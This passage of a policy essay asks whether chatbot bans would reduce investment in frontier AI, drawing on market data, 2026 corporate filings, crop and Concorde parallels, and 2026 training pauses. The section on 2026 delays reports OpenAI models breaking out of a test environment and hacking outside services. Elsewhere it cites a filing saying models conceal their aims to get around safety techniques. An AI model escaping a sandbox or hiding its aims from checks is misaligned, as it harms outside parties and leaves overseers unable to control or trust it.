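This is mainly a reason to write rules for all chatbots instead of orders against one. Supporters of bans would generally agree, and Europe's AI Act and the proposed American laws apply to every developer. But privacy orders, nuisance suits and network blocks almost always target a single company.

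Rules that apply to every company can still help the largest ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors shortly after the GDPR took effect. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained market share relative to its smaller rivals. A frontier developer can likewise spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over billions of dollars in sales, which a startup can't do.

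Campaigners may not mind if startups disappear, since a government can watch three large companies more easily than thirty small ones. That would be an advantage if the government then restricted the three. Otherwise, the remaining companies would have fewer competitors and higher profits, and so more money to spend on frontier models.

Other countries could gain as well. Zhou reports that Anthropic warns investors that stricter rules in the West may let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell their products faster. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, because it would like lighter rules or at least equal ones, but its customers do have alternatives. Sacra reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. American companies such as Fireworks run it for their customers on servers in the United States and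 keep none of the data. A business that lost access to Claude could therefore use a Chinese model without sending anything to China.

Chinese developers could take only limited advantage of this. American export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips, and serving new customers would leave fewer chips for research. American developers say that some Chinese companies also train their models on replies from American ones, so slower progress in America might slow them too. A ban in the West would probably hurt American companies more than it helped Chinese ones, at least at first. How long that would last depends on how quickly China can make or buy better chips.

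When a country bans a chatbot, its customers there may switch to last year's open-weight model. This weaker product would reduce the harm to some of them, but it may increase the harm to others if it has fewer safeguards. But running a downloaded model doesn't bring in revenue to fund the next one. The continued availability of open-weight models is therefore a good objection to the claim that bans remove AI from a country, but a weaker objection to the claim that bans reduce investment in frontier models.

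### Models that earn money without being sold

A frontier model is useful to its developer before any customer pays for it. Anthropic says in its filing, as quoted by Nolan, that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. In the amended filing, according to Rijo, the company adds that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.

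Under a service ban, a developer that could not sell its best model in Europe, or anywhere, could still use it internally to write software, design experiments and help train the next model. If that work became valuable enough, the company might even prefer to keep its best models to itself, and the revenue that a ban threatens would matter less to its decisions.

AI developers still need money for computing, however. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, by Sacra's figures, and took in $33.2 billion from customers. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could go without some of its revenue for years if it did not have to keep paying for new data centres. Investors will fund a company that keeps its models private only as long as they expect an eventual return. A long ban in most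 of the company's markets would damage that expectation, even if the company kept using all its models internally.

Competition gives developers another reason to keep building frontier models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this weighs the cost of the next model against the risk of falling behind, which could mean losing its whole business. If a ban cut the expected return on the model by a tenth, falling behind would still be much worse.

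Some developers also have other sources of money. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and gives its models away. Governments that see AI as a source of military or economic power could subsidise it even if nobody bought a subscription.

Few governments could replace the money that private investors provide, and those that tried would have to justify the spending to voters. Anthropic's commitments alone are about as large as the American defence budget for 2025, though the company will pay them over almost two decades. The race would probably slow down if private money became scarce, but that would take a far greater threat to investment than any service ban has posed.

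### Two technologies that lost their markets abroad

In farming and aviation, some makers gave up the next version of a product after foreign buyers or governments refused the current one. These cases are closer parallels to chatbot bans than the best-known examples of technological restraint, which are weapons that governments paid for and later cancelled. The weapons are poor guides here because nobody had to change the minds of private investors.

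In May 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a wheat that it had genetically modified to survive its weedkiller. The crop was close to approval in North America, but farmers there feared it would lose them export sales. About half of American wheat went abroad, and buyers in Europe and Japan had said they would not accept modified grain. Foreign opposition was not the only reason for the decision, since Monsanto also said that farmers were planting less of the type of wheat it had modified.

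The case shows that resistance abroad can stop a product at home if much of the market is foreign. Wheat from many farms goes into the same silos, so a foreign buyer who wanted to avoid modified wheat might have to refuse all of it, and an American farmer could lose export sales because of what a neighbour planted. AI is harder to stop this way because a company can close its service in Europe and keep serving customers in Texas as before. Modified maize and soybeans, which went largely to animal feed, faced less resistance from buyers than wheat did. The world's area of modified crops almost tripled between 1998 and 2004, while the EU approved no new ones for most of that time.

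In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. Airlines had taken options on dozens of Concordes, but only British Airways and Air France flew them, and nobody built another supersonic passenger aircraft for half a century. The ban was permanent and covered the best routes in the largest market, and engineers could not eliminate the sonic boom at a reasonable price. High fuel costs might have ended Concorde even without the ban.

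A chatbot ban would come closest to lowering the incentive to build frontier models if it depended on something developers cannot yet do, such as guaranteeing that a model's statements about people are accurate or that it will never act against its instructions. European regulators have legal arguments for requiring accuracy, but so far they have accepted partial improvements. This is understandable, because strict enforcement would remove every chatbot from the market.

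### What delayed frontier work in 2026

Several frontier projects slowed down in 2026, mostly because of what developers found in their own models. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. The company then paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks, for the newest models OpenAI planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company was also responding to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest cyber risk level in its safety rules.

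OpenAI slowed Astra's release in early August, citing the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason. In September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

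| Delay in 2026 | Main reason | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | Models hacked outside services; cyber risk from Astra | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Too little evidence that safeguards worked | The run itself | Still on hold in mid-August |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Never released as planned; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
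| Anthropic's next model | Voluntary pacing | The first stage of training | Six weeks |
| US export order against Anthropic | Government's fear of misuse in cyberattacks | Use of two models | 18 days |

During the training pauses, OpenAI stopped some of its training but kept selling ChatGPT, which is almost the reverse of a service ban. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work also continued. The pauses delayed frontier training directly rather than by reducing revenue.

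The law may still have contributed to them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says that failures of AI agents can affect investors through legal liability and tighter regulation. A company that has accidentally hacked somebody else's servers has good reason to fear lawsuits if it happens again. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it would delay Astra. Legal pressure could therefore slow development by making accidents more expensive, even if it hardly affects what companies expect to earn from sales. OpenAI has not said how much such pressure contributed, so this is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

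Voluntary pauses are easy to end. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if it could not control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, Axios reports. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will support slowing down only if the whole industry does so. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had led to OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". OpenAI had already said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

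### Whether slower would mean safer

Supporters of bans hope to gain time for safety research, and that time has some value. Nolan reports that Anthropic admits in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their aims, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. If models are improving faster than the methods for checking them, an extra year could matter a lot.

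Whether a year's delay from a ban is useful depends on what the ban slows. Lost revenue gives a company a reason to spend less, but the company decides where to cut. It might train a smaller model, or it might dismiss safety researchers, whose work brings in little money directly, and keep the people who build the next product. If a rule requires safety tests before release, the company cannot cut those tests to save money.

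A ban that slows releases more than research could make the public less safe in one respect. Outsiders find many of a model's faults by using it. If developers kept their best models for internal work, fewer independent researchers could examine them, and governments would have less warning of what the models could do. But criminals could not use the models either, unless they stole them. This would reduce the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for a very dangerous model that benefit would probably outweigh the loss of outside testing.

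A ban could also shift business to competitors. European and American authorities can most easily restrict companies with offices, assets and customers in their countries, and these also tend to be the companies that answer regulators' questions. If their business moves to a developer that publishes no safety tests, the frontier may advance a little more slowly, but the companies close to it may be more dangerous.

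A rush may also follow a delay. Anthropic and its suppliers have data centre contracts that run into the 2040s, and a service ban would not stop construction. If developers trained fewer models for a year while new computers kept arriving, they could train much larger ones as soon as the restrictions ended. For this reason, people who want a lasting slowdown tend to prefer restricting chips or training over restricting chatbots.

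Bans could still reduce danger without slowing AI development. If a large market admitted only models that had passed demanding tests for cyberattacks, deception and resistance to shutdown, developers would have a commercial reason to pass them. A company that could pass them cheaply would lose no money and build its next model on schedule. The ban would not make AI a worse investment for that company, but it would better protect the model's users and anyone else the model might harm.
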